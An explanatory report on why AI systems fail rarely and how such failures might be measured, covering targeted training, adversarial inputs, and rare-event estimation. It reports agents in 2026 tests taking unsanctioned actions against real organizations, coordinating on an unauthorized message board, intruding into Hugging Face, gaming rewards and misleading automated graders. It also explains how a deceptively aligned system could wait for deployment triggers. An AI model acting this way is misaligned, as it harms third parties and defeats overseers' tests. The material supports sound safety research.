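### What developers add to the training data

Developers don't have to train on cases in the same proportions as they occur in use. OpenAI worked with more than 170 psychiatrists, psychologists and primary-care doctors, whose tasks included writing ideal responses to mental-health prompts. It then post-trained its GPT-5 model to recognize distress and guide people toward professional help. OpenAI doesn't say what share of the training data these examples made up, but it didn't have to be as low as one message in 10,000.

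On a test of more than 1,000 difficult conversations about mental health, OpenAI's automated graders judged that 92% of the updated model's responses met the company's standards, compared with 27% for the version released two months earlier. The share rose from 77% to 91% on suicide and self-harm, and from 50% to 97% on emotional reliance. OpenAI estimates that responses falling short of its standards became 65% to 80% less common in actual use in these areas. Changes to the product, such as sending sensitive conversations to safer models, may account for part of that decline.

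A model good enough to be ChatGPT's default handled most of the difficult mental-health conversations in this test badly, as one would expect if training constrains behavior weakly on rare inputs. Targeted training then corrected much of the problem within a few months. The tests were deliberately hard, so the failure rates don't describe typical conversations. OpenAI also wrote the standards and chose the test cases. Clinicians who compared the new model with the older GPT-4o found a smaller improvement, with 39% to 52% fewer undesired responses, and agreed with one another only 71% to 77% of the time.

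Adding examples helps only if the developer knows what a sensitive conversation looks like. Later work by OpenAI dealt with risks that become clear only over time, where the signals may be scattered across messages or appear within an otherwise ordinary exchange. A system that judges each message separately would miss these. In OpenAI's own tests, responses in everyday chats were broadly comparable with and without its remedy, which it calls safety summaries. This suggests the improvement didn't make responses to common inputs worse, unlike in the trick-question example, where the single parameter t had to serve both kinds of question.

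Developers can also fail to anticipate a whole kind of situation. OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes limited internal use of a model that could work unaided for long periods. Users ran into new kinds of failure that the company's tests had missed, and OpenAI paused access. It built new tests from the failures and improved the model's training and monitoring before restoring limited access. The situations were rare in OpenAI's data and tests, even though long unsupervised tasks were the model's ordinary work.

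### Inputs that someone is looking for

How often an input occurs by chance can be a poor guide to how often a system will receive it, because people may send it deliberately. Suppose a certain kind of prompt makes a model produce dangerous instructions and would come up by chance once in a billion requests. A service with 100 million requests a day would receive it about once every ten days. If people who want the instructions discover the prompt and send it 10,000 times a day, it becomes one request in 10,000.

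Alignment Research Center's *Estimating Tail Risk in Neural Networks* identifies two ways users can get past adversarial training. They may try inputs that the developer's testers never considered, or they may deliberately search for inputs that cause harm, with more resources than the testers had. The second seriously limits adversarial training for a popular system, because the developer has to find the dangerous inputs before release, while the public can search for as long as the system is available.

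Hostile users search for inputs that make a model fail, so a developer can't dismiss a failure because the input is unlikely. Their attacks succeed because training has left the model's behavior on some unusual inputs uncontrolled. In the Redwood Research project, too, people who searched for the classifier's failures found them far faster than they would have by reading at random.

### Frequent failures in tests of AI agents

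Some of the most serious incidents of 2026 involved failures that weren't rare under the conditions in which they occurred. In July 2026, the UK AI Security Institute (AISI), which tests the capabilities of leading models, ran a cybersecurity challenge 122 times with seven models. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, published in August, agents took 19 unsanctioned actions against real people or organizations in 10 of those runs. AISI's investigation has found no resulting harm.

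Nine of the ten runs used Anthropic's Mythos 5, which AISI had used in 43 runs, so its failure rate in this test was about 21%. The tenth used OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol, which failed in one of 35 runs, or about 3%. If the 43 runs were independent, the plausible range for Mythos 5's failure rate would be roughly 11% to 35%. The real uncertainty is larger because some later agents used what earlier ones had left behind, and most of the 19 actions were part of one sustained effort by a single agent.

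The conditions were unusual because AISI had deliberately given the agents open internet access and switched off the developers' misuse filters. In some runs, a mistake in the prompt led the agent to believe that the challenge had no permitted solution. But agents also went out of bounds in some runs where they had the instructions they needed. AISI says it can't tell how likely such behavior is elsewhere, or to what extent the agents believed they were in a fictional scenario.

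A larger incident earlier the same month involved tens of thousands of agents that OpenAI had launched on a cybersecurity test, each meant to work in isolation. In *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration*, Wijk, Cotra and Greenblatt (2026) found that about 1,200 of the agents communicated on an unauthorized message board and that about 700 of those joined an intrusion into Hugging Face, which hosts AI models and datasets. Wijk and Cotra work at METR, which evaluates AI models, and Greenblatt works at Redwood Research.

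Whether this was a rare failure depends on which agents are counted. The 700 agents were at most a few percent of all the agents OpenAI launched, but over 90% of the 533 agents active on the board during the attack joined in. The failure rate fₖ was therefore close to 1 for agents that had found the board, and the overall rate was low because qₖ, the share of agents that found it, was small.

In its technical report, OpenAI describes the incident as an "outlier scenario" that required several things to coincide. The test contained tasks that may have been impossible, the models kept working for a very long time, and messages from other agents drew them away from their assigned goals. No model had ever solved 198 of the test's 898 tasks (22%), yet these made up 93% of the tasks that agents discussed on the board. On average, an unsolved task came up there about 47 times as often as any other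 task.

The combination may have been rare, but its parts were not. OpenAI says that models commonly find unintended ways to earn a reward in training and testing, and that it can't easily ensure every problem has the intended solution at the scale of its training runs. Training sometimes rewarded models for results they reached by going outside a task's limits, which encouraged them to do it again. This behavior became more common during at least one of the training runs behind the main model in the incident.

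Reinforcement learning has nearly the opposite effect of gradient dilution, because rewarded behavior becomes more frequent and so appears in more of the later training examples. According to OpenAI, agents only rarely used improvised channels to contact one another during training, and the overall rate stayed roughly constant in the run it examined. But training made the more serious instances, such as agents sharing data they weren't meant to share, much more frequent.

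It is unclear how much of this would carry over to ordinary use. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) emphasizes that the models operated under reduced safeguards and that the main one was an internal research model. In preliminary experiments on the same cybersecurity test, OpenAI found that the model's tendency to compromise systems outside the task could fall more than a hundredfold when it ran with the instructions and software used in OpenAI's products. Even a reduction that large can leave many failures at scale. If agents misbehaved in 5% of runs without those instructions and software and in 0.05% with them, a million runs would still include 500 failures.

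### Systems that would wait for a real opportunity

The hardest case for any argument based on frequency is a system that hides its aims. The Alignment Research Center calls a system deceptively aligned if its aims are harmful but it pretends to be harmless. Such a system would behave well whenever it suspected a test and act on its aims only when it judged the opportunity to be real. Its training data could therefore contain any number of apparent opportunities without ever producing the behavior the developer wants to train away.

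*Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* describes how the system could tell training from deployment by waiting for a condition that is easy to check but hard for a developer to fake. One example is the appearance of the factors of RSA-2048, a 617-digit number that nobody has yet factored. Anyone can check proposed factors by multiplying them, so testers can't fake them, but somebody may well publish the real ones after the system is in use. The date is a simpler clue. Reweighting can't help when a condition never holds in training, because that condition lies outside the training distribution.

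A system that couldn't tell training from use might misbehave at random instead, in the hope that the chosen moment was real. Suppose that it behaves well with probability p at each decision, that the developer checks n decisions in training, and that the system then makes m decisions in use. It succeeds if it behaves well throughout training and misbehaves at least once afterward, which has a probability of

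pⁿ(1 − pᵐ)

Suppose a system behaves well on each decision with probability p, independently, over n decisions in training and m in use. The probability that it passes training and then misbehaves at least once in use is largest when pᵐ = n/(n + m). If such a system got through training undetected, it would misbehave at least once in use with probability m/(n + m). With training 100 times as long as use, that is about 1%. But a popular service makes far more decisions than people can check. With a million checked decisions and 100 million in use, the probability is 99%. The system would misbehave about once in 22 million decisions, so it would pass all million checks about 95% of the time.

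That failure would be rare on every kind of input, including the most common, so oversampling rare inputs wouldn't remove it. But *Relaxed adversarial training for inner alignment* points out that such a system may place more weight on some inputs than others and misbehave mainly on those. If people also have the most to lose on those inputs, a low average failure rate is especially misleading.

Christiano gives a reason why common inputs might still help researchers detect rare failures. A system that pursues a harmful aim competently must use abilities it learned in training, because training improves only the parts of a network that affect its behavior during training. The parts that produce a deliberate failure should therefore be active on ordinary inputs, even if the failure occurs only on an unusual one. Researchers could then look for them in the network's internal activity without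 finding the input that triggers the failure. He considers the argument subtle, and it wouldn't apply to mistakes that need no special competence.

None of the incidents of 2026 is a confirmed case of a system waiting until it was outside testing to misbehave. The agents misbehaved during tests, where a cautious deceiver would have behaved well, and their written reasoning often stated their plans openly. OpenAI found that the agents had tried to mislead the automated graders but found little evidence that they had tried to deceive human reviewers. This is evidence against deliberate waiting in these models, but we can't infer much from it about how often other systems would wait, because a system that waited successfully would have the same clean record as a harmless one.

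### Which cases fit the weak-constraint claim

Dangerous driving situations fit the claim best, since they are rare in ordinary data and each can be fatal. But the claim assumes that training data keeps its natural proportions, and developers can add examples of dangers they can recognize or simulate. Conversations about suicide or psychosis fit the claim only until a developer decides to train for them. After that, the difficulty is defining good behavior and detecting the subtler cases, which has little to do with how rare the conversations are.

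Hostile inputs are naturally rare, and training may leave behavior on them almost undetermined. Attackers can seek them out, however, so the risk depends on how much effort an attack takes. At first, training may also leave behavior almost undetermined in situations the developer did not anticipate, such as the first long unsupervised tasks. These situations stop being rare in training soon after the developer notices them. That delay is acceptable if early mistakes are minor, but not if one of them is a catastrophe.

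The agents' unsanctioned actions mostly don't involve rare inputs. The tasks that led to them made up a substantial part of the tests, and training had rewarded similar behavior. Giving rare inputs more weight would do little if the reward still favored the wrong behavior, so the developer first needs to correct what training rewards. The low-stakes argument would also support that correction.

The claim concerns inputs that carry a small weight in the loss, so it does not cover a system that waits for a real opportunity. That system's behavior would depend on a condition that carries no weight in the loss, or on a random choice too infrequent for anyone to observe. Whether such systems will arise depends on inductive bias, and a developer who wanted to rule them out would have to detect a failure that testing had never produced.

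## Can rare failures be measured before they happen?

The simplest way to measure a failure rate is to run a system on many inputs and count the failures. A count of zero only sets an upper limit on the rate. A system that fails on a fraction p of inputs passes n independent tests with a probability of about e^(−pn), which drops to 5% when pn is about 3. After n tests without a failure, a developer can therefore be 95% confident that the failure rate is below about 3/n, a result known as the rule of three.

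If a model passes 100,000 tests, its failure rate is probably below three in 100,000, but a service with 100 million requests a day could still fail 3,000 times a day. In 2016, Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of RAND applied the same reasoning to self-driving cars. To show with 95% confidence that its cars do no worse than the American average of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles, a company would have to drive them 275 million miles without a death. That would take 100 cars about 12.5 years, driving day and night at 25 miles an hour. Measuring the death rate to within 20% would take the same fleet about 8.8 billion miles, or 400 years.

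### Kinds of input that tests never include

The rule of three limits the total failure rate, and only if the tests resemble the inputs in use. It gives little assurance about any particular rare kind of input, because the tests may not include that kind at all. Schwarzer and Niekum (2026), in *Training Agents to Fail Predictably*, give the probability that a kind with a share ε of inputs is missing from m tests but turns up at least once in N uses:

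(1 − ε)^m [1 − (1 − ε)^N]

If one input in a million is of a certain kind, a random sample of 100,000 inputs has about a 90% chance of containing none of that kind, but the system should meet about 100 of them among 100 million inputs in use.

A tester can estimate the remaining risk better when the model fails on many rare kinds of input. Suppose that a thousand kinds each make up one in a million inputs and the model fails on all of them. About 95 of the kinds will appear in the 100,000 tests, about 90 of them exactly once. Turing's estimate from those 90 is that about 90 in every 100,000 future inputs will belong to a failing kind that the tests missed, which is correct, though it doesn't identify the missed kinds. If there is only one failing kind, the tests will usually show no failures, and Turing's estimate will be zero.

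### Searching for failures and correcting for the search

Importance sampling, which Carey used to speed up the choice of a safe policy, can also estimate how often a failure occurs. Let p(x) be the natural probability of input x, let g(x) be its probability under a search that makes failures common, and let F(x) be 1 if the model fails on x and 0 otherwise. After n draws from g, the estimated failure rate is

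(1/n) Σ F(xᵢ) · p(xᵢ)/g(xᵢ)

Suppose the model fails on one input in a billion, and the search raises this to one in ten by making every failing input 100 million times as likely to be drawn. A thousand draws then include about 100 failures, each given a weight of 10⁻⁸ to correct for the oversampling, so the estimated failure rate is 100 × 10⁻⁸/1,000 = 10⁻⁹. This estimate will typically be within about 10% of the true rate. Ordinary sampling would need about 100 billion inputs to be as accurate. But if the search never reaches some group of failing inputs, the estimate omits them, and there is no way to tell this from the result.

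In *Estimating the Probabilities of Rare Outputs in Language Models*, Wu and Hilton (2024) tested this approach on language models with one, two and four layers. Their inputs were random strings of eight types, such as Spanish words or fragments of Python code. As a stand-in for a harmful act, they studied how often a model gave a particular token its highest score. They first ran each model on about 4.3 billion strings to find the true probabilities, then picked tokens with probabilities between one in a billion and one in 100,000. Each method was limited to about 65,000 runs, too few for ordinary sampling to be useful.

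One version of importance sampling favors input tokens according to how much they raise the target token's score, and treats each position separately. Another takes a random walk through possible inputs, changing one token at a time, so it can find tokens that matter only in combination.

Wu and Hilton also tried activation extrapolation, which estimates the probability of a failure without searching for inputs that cause it. Their main version records the model's internal activity just before it computes its scores, as a list of numbers for each of the 65,000 inputs. It splits each list into a component along one direction that matters for the target token, and a remainder. It then pairs every component with every remainder, which yields about 4.3 billion combinations, and counts how many would make the model choose the target token. If the two parts were independent and contributed equally,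 an event with probability p would need only about 1/√p samples instead of 1/p, or about 32,000 instead of a billion for a one-in-a-billion event. A simpler version fits a bell curve to the gap between the target token's score and the highest score, and estimates the probability from the curve's tail.

Wu and Hilton compared the methods using a loss of P/Q − ln(P/Q) − 1, where P is the true probability and Q is the estimate. The loss is 1.4 for an estimate ten times too high and 6.7 for one ten times too low. The table gives the average loss, so lower is better.

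| Method | 1 layer | 2 layers | 4 layers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Best constant guess | 2.49 | 2.59 | 2.62 |
| Bell curve | 2.36 | 2.50 | 2.48 |
| Recombined activity | 1.70 | 2.09 | 2.16 |
| Importance sampling, separate positions | 1.37 | 1.70 | 1.92 |
| Importance sampling, random walk | 1.55 | 1.65 | 1.48 |

Importance sampling performed best at every model size, but even the best result on the largest model is rough. Its loss of 1.48 is what a single estimate would get if it were about four times too low or eleven times too high. The results also overstate how well the methods would work in practice, because Wu and Hilton first adjusted the estimates with a formula fitted to other tokens' true probabilities, which nobody would have. Recombining activity stopped improving when they gave it many more samples, so its main weakness is probably the assumption that the two parts are independent.

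Wu and Hilton still expect extrapolation to matter when searching for inputs that cause a failure is impractical. Their example is a model that computes SHA-256, a cryptographic function that turns any input into 256 random-looking bits. Nobody knows a practical way to find an input that gives a chosen output, but treating the function as random gives an estimate of 2⁻²⁵⁶ for that output's probability.

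### Splitting a rare event into likelier steps

Multilevel splitting breaks one very unlikely event into a series of fairly likely ones. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* applies it to the same three models and the same range of probabilities. The method starts with artificial activity patterns drawn from a distribution fitted to the model's activity on ordinary inputs. It ranks them by how close the target token is to having the highest score, discards those below a threshold, and replaces them with copies of the rest. It then changes the copies slightly at random, keeping them above the threshold, and repeats the process with a higher threshold until the target token has the highest score. Multiplying together the fractions kept in each round gives the estimated probability. If half the patterns are kept each round, 30 rounds reach a probability of about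 one in a billion.

Importance sampling often found no examples of the rarest events and returned an estimate of zero, the worst possible error in a safety test. Recombining activity avoided zeros but tended to overestimate, especially for the rarest events. Splitting was less biased. When errors in both directions counted about equally, it was the most accurate method on the one-layer and four-layer models and roughly tied with recombination on the two-layer model. When underestimates were penalized much more heavily, recombination did better than splitting because it mostly overestimated. Splitting seriously underestimated some probabilities, mainly on strings of hexadecimal characters. The researchers attribute these errors to a poor fit between their assumed distribution and the model's real activity.

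These experiments concern one token, but a harmful response may be hundreds of tokens long. Dorman, Gillman and colleagues (2026), in *Rare Event Analysis of Large Language Models*, extend the approach to whole passages from a small model trained on children's stories. Among other things, they estimate how often it writes something very hard to read. Their software cuts a finished story at some point, has the model rewrite the rest, and accepts or rejects the new version in a way that favors unusual text. It then corrects the probabilities for this bias, as importance sampling does. *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* also describes work by Angell and colleagues, who alter a model's internal activity to make harmful answers to a fixed prompt common, then calculate how often the original model would give them. This needs far fewer samples than asking the original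 model repeatedly, but covers only prompts the tester already has.

### Extrapolating from near misses

Another approach uses the information in prompts that almost cause a failure. Erik Jones and colleagues described it in *Forecasting Rare Language Model Behaviors* (2025). For each test prompt, they estimate the probability p that the model would give a harmful response, which may be far too small to show up in one attempt. They convert it to a score:

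ψ = −ln(−ln p)

When test prompts are ranked by score, the highest scores tend to rise in a straight line against the logarithm of the prompts' rarity. Extending the line gives a forecast for prompts too rare to appear in the test.

Suppose one prompt in 100 has at least a one-in-a-million chance of producing a harmful response, and one prompt in 1,000 has at least a one-in-a-thousand chance. The logarithm of the probability halves with this tenfold increase in rarity. If that trend continues, the forecast probability of a harmful response is about 3% for the worst prompt in 10,000, 18% for the worst in 100,000 and 42% for the worst in a million. A test of 1,000 prompts might well have produced no harmful responses. Jones and colleagues reported that such forecasts could predict several kinds of bad behavior at up to a thousand times as many queries as were tested.

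Schwarzer and Niekum found that fitting a line to a few top scores makes the forecast too high on average, even if the scores follow a perfectly straight line. With ten scores and 100 times as many uses as tests, the average forecast matches the score of the worst prompt expected in 4.6 times that many uses. *Training ML Models with Predictable Failures* calls over-prediction the safer direction of error. But Schwarzer and Niekum caution that the size of the error varies with the test and the model, so a developer can't rely on it as a margin of safety. The forecast is too low if scores rise faster than the line, and it can be far too low if the test lacks a dangerous kind of prompt that later turns up.

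Schwarzer and Niekum took prompts marked as toxic from WildChat, a collection of real conversations with chatbots, and forecast the highest probability that a response would begin with an offensive word. The forecast understated the risk for all eleven models they tested, which had from 270 million to 32 billion parameters. In one example, which they chose because its error was large, the forecast was about 60 times too low.

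The accuracy of such forecasts depends on whether behavior on rare prompts follows from behavior on common ones, the question that divides the three views of rare inputs. If it does, near misses on common prompts help predict failures on rare ones. If the two are unrelated, no forecasting method that relies only on common prompts can work, as Schwarzer and Niekum point out.

### Training models so that their failures can be forecast

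Schwarzer and Niekum tried changing the model instead of the forecasting method. During fine-tuning, they repeatedly split a set of inputs into a small mock test and a larger mock deployment, forecast the worst scores in the deployment from the test, and use the squared error of the forecast as a loss. A model could reduce this loss by becoming uniformly dangerous. Something similar happened in an early version, where the forecast improved but the highest probability of a failure on new inputs rose from about 0.11 to over 0.5. The main method prevents this by using only the parts of the gradient that would lower a risk score.

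In one experiment, the system prompt gave a model with 600 million parameters a password it must never reveal. Prompts that an algorithm optimized to extract the password made up 0.32% of the inputs, so a test of 44 prompts usually contained none, while a deployment of 891 usually contained at least one. The new training cut the squared forecast error on new passwords by a factor of about 60. Training the model directly not to reveal passwords reduced leaks about as much as the new training did, but cut the forecast error by a factor of less than 6. In the other main experiment, an agent had to cross a grid where about 0.15% of layouts contained many traps. The new training cut the error 14-fold, but ordinary training for higher reward reduced it just as much.

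The rare kinds of input in these experiments are much more common than one in a million, and the deployments were only about 20 times the size of the tests. The method needs examples of the rare kind during training, and Schwarzer and Niekum tested it only on new inputs of the kinds they had trained on. On the toxic prompts, their first attempt ruined the models' ordinary replies. A gentler version left those replies intact and cut the error to about a third.

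Training against a measurement can also make the measurement unreliable. The risk score in the password experiment covered only the first token of a reply, so a model could have learned to leak the password later in the reply. Schwarzer and Niekum checked for this in 8,064 longer replies from models with 4 billion parameters. The original model leaked the password in 388 of them, including 170 where the leak came only after the first token, and the trained model never leaked it.

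### Estimating the risk from a model's internals

The Alignment Research Center proposes to estimate the chance of a catastrophe by analyzing how a network computes its output, without finding any input that causes one. Suppose an action counts as catastrophic only when 20 internal features are all strongly active, and each is independently active on one input in 100. The probability is then (1/100)²⁰, or 10⁻⁴⁰. Such an event is too rare to find by sampling, but someone who had identified the features could calculate its probability. The proposal assumes that a second program can recognize catastrophic actions fairly reliably.

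For a whole network, the center describes a method that starts with a distribution of inputs and works forward one layer at a time. In the simplest version, the software summarizes each layer's activity by its averages and by how its parts vary together, then uses this summary to calculate the same quantities for the next layer. The last layer's summary gives an estimate of the probability of catastrophe. The estimate need not be precise, because a system that sometimes chose to cause harm should do so much more often than a harmless one would by accident.

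The center called this framework fundamentally flawed in 2024, for two reasons. The first is that working layer by layer discards information about how the network computed each value. For example, a network's first layer might calculate a complicated yes-or-no function of the input, and its second layer might calculate the function again and check that the answers match. The answers will always match, but a method that treats them as unrelated coin flips will estimate the probability of a match at 50%.

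The second reason concerns a function that is either zero everywhere or equal to one on a single input out of N, where the two cases are equally likely and too hard to tell apart. A sensible estimate of the chance of getting a one is 1/(2N). A method that considers only activity patterns that real inputs can produce must estimate zero unless it finds that input. If the method also allows impossible patterns, it will go wrong on any network that checks its own activity for consistency. The center also acknowledged that its methods had not yet beaten importance sampling.

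An estimate that is a smooth function of the parameters could also serve as a training target. If P̂(θ) is the estimated probability of catastrophe, the developer could minimize

L(θ) + λP̂(θ)

where L is the ordinary expected loss and λ sets the weight on the danger. With sampling, a danger that occurs once in a trillion inputs almost never contributes to a gradient, however large its weight. With a calculated estimate, it could contribute at every step. Wu and Hilton note that training against an importance-sampling estimate amounts to adversarial training, because the estimate comes from failures that a search has found. Only a method that needs no such examples would let a developer train against a danger that nobody had ever sampled. Training would also push the model toward any setting where the estimate is low, including settings where it is wrong, so an estimator that is adequate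 for measurement may still be a poor target.

The center's paper *Estimating the expected output of wide random MLPs more efficiently than sampling* (Wu, Lecomte and colleagues, 2026) gives the first strong evidence that calculation can outperform sampling, though in a very simple case. It studies plain networks with random parameters and inputs that follow a bell curve. The algorithm describes each layer's activity by cumulants, a series of quantities that begins with the averages and covariances and continues with measures of how far the distribution departs from a bell curve. Keeping more of the series takes longer but gives a better estimate of the network's average output.

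For networks of a fixed depth and sufficiently small errors, the calculation provably reaches a given accuracy faster than sampling by a factor proportional to the network's width. The proof covers polynomial activation functions, which are simpler than those in most real networks. In experiments on networks with four hidden layers of 256 units and a standard activation function, the calculation beat sampling over a ten-million-fold range of computing budgets, sometimes by a factor of more than 100. Its advantage grew as the event became rarer. In another experiment, the method trained one network to imitate another without running any samples through either.

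Wu and colleagues think this could lead to models with a much lower risk of catastrophe, but extending it from random to trained networks is a large step. The Alignment Research Center itself warned in 2024 that treating a trained network as a random one would give a terrible estimate. Training creates structure that a random network lacks, and a deliberate failure would depend on that structure. The method also needs a precise mathematical description of the inputs, which exists for board games and simulated environments but not for the requests people send to a chatbot.

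### Features that interpretability tools miss

Rare inputs count for little when researchers search a network for dangerous features, just as they do in training. A sparse autoencoder, the tool that OpenAI's researchers used to study emergent misalignment, learns a list of features by reconstructing the network's activity on a large sample of text. Its loss is an average over that sample, so a feature that is active on one token in a billion does almost nothing to lower it. The autoencoder can learn only a limited number of features, and it learns those that lower the loss more. Huang and colleagues found a similar rule for narrow networks.

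In 2024, Anthropic researchers trained sparse autoencoders with up to 34 million features on Claude 3 Sonnet. The model could name all the boroughs of London, but the researchers found features for only about 60% of them. For chemical elements, cities, animals and foods, a concept was more likely to have its own feature the more often it appeared in the training data. Larger autoencoders covered rarer concepts. A concept had an even chance of having its own feature when its frequency was roughly one divided by the number of features in use.

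Giving rare concepts more weight helps here too. Aashiq Muhamed, Mona Diab and Virginia Smith (2024) trained sparse autoencoders on text about a single subject, with a loss that emphasized the examples they reconstructed worst. These autoencoders captured rare concepts in the subject better than general-purpose ones did. As with reweighting, someone has to know which subject to choose, and the training text must contain the concept at least occasionally.

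Missing features may matter less for deliberate harm if Christiano is right that a competent failure must reuse abilities the network needs on ordinary inputs. Those abilities would appear in a typical sample, though a feature active only during the failure would still be missed. The Alignment Research Center suggests calculating the autoencoder's loss over a distribution that includes catastrophic inputs, instead of relying on a sample. But that loss would still be an average, and a feature that represented lethality could be vital for predicting a catastrophe while adding almost nothing to the description of typical activity. The center calls the choice of a better loss one of the main open questions for its approach.
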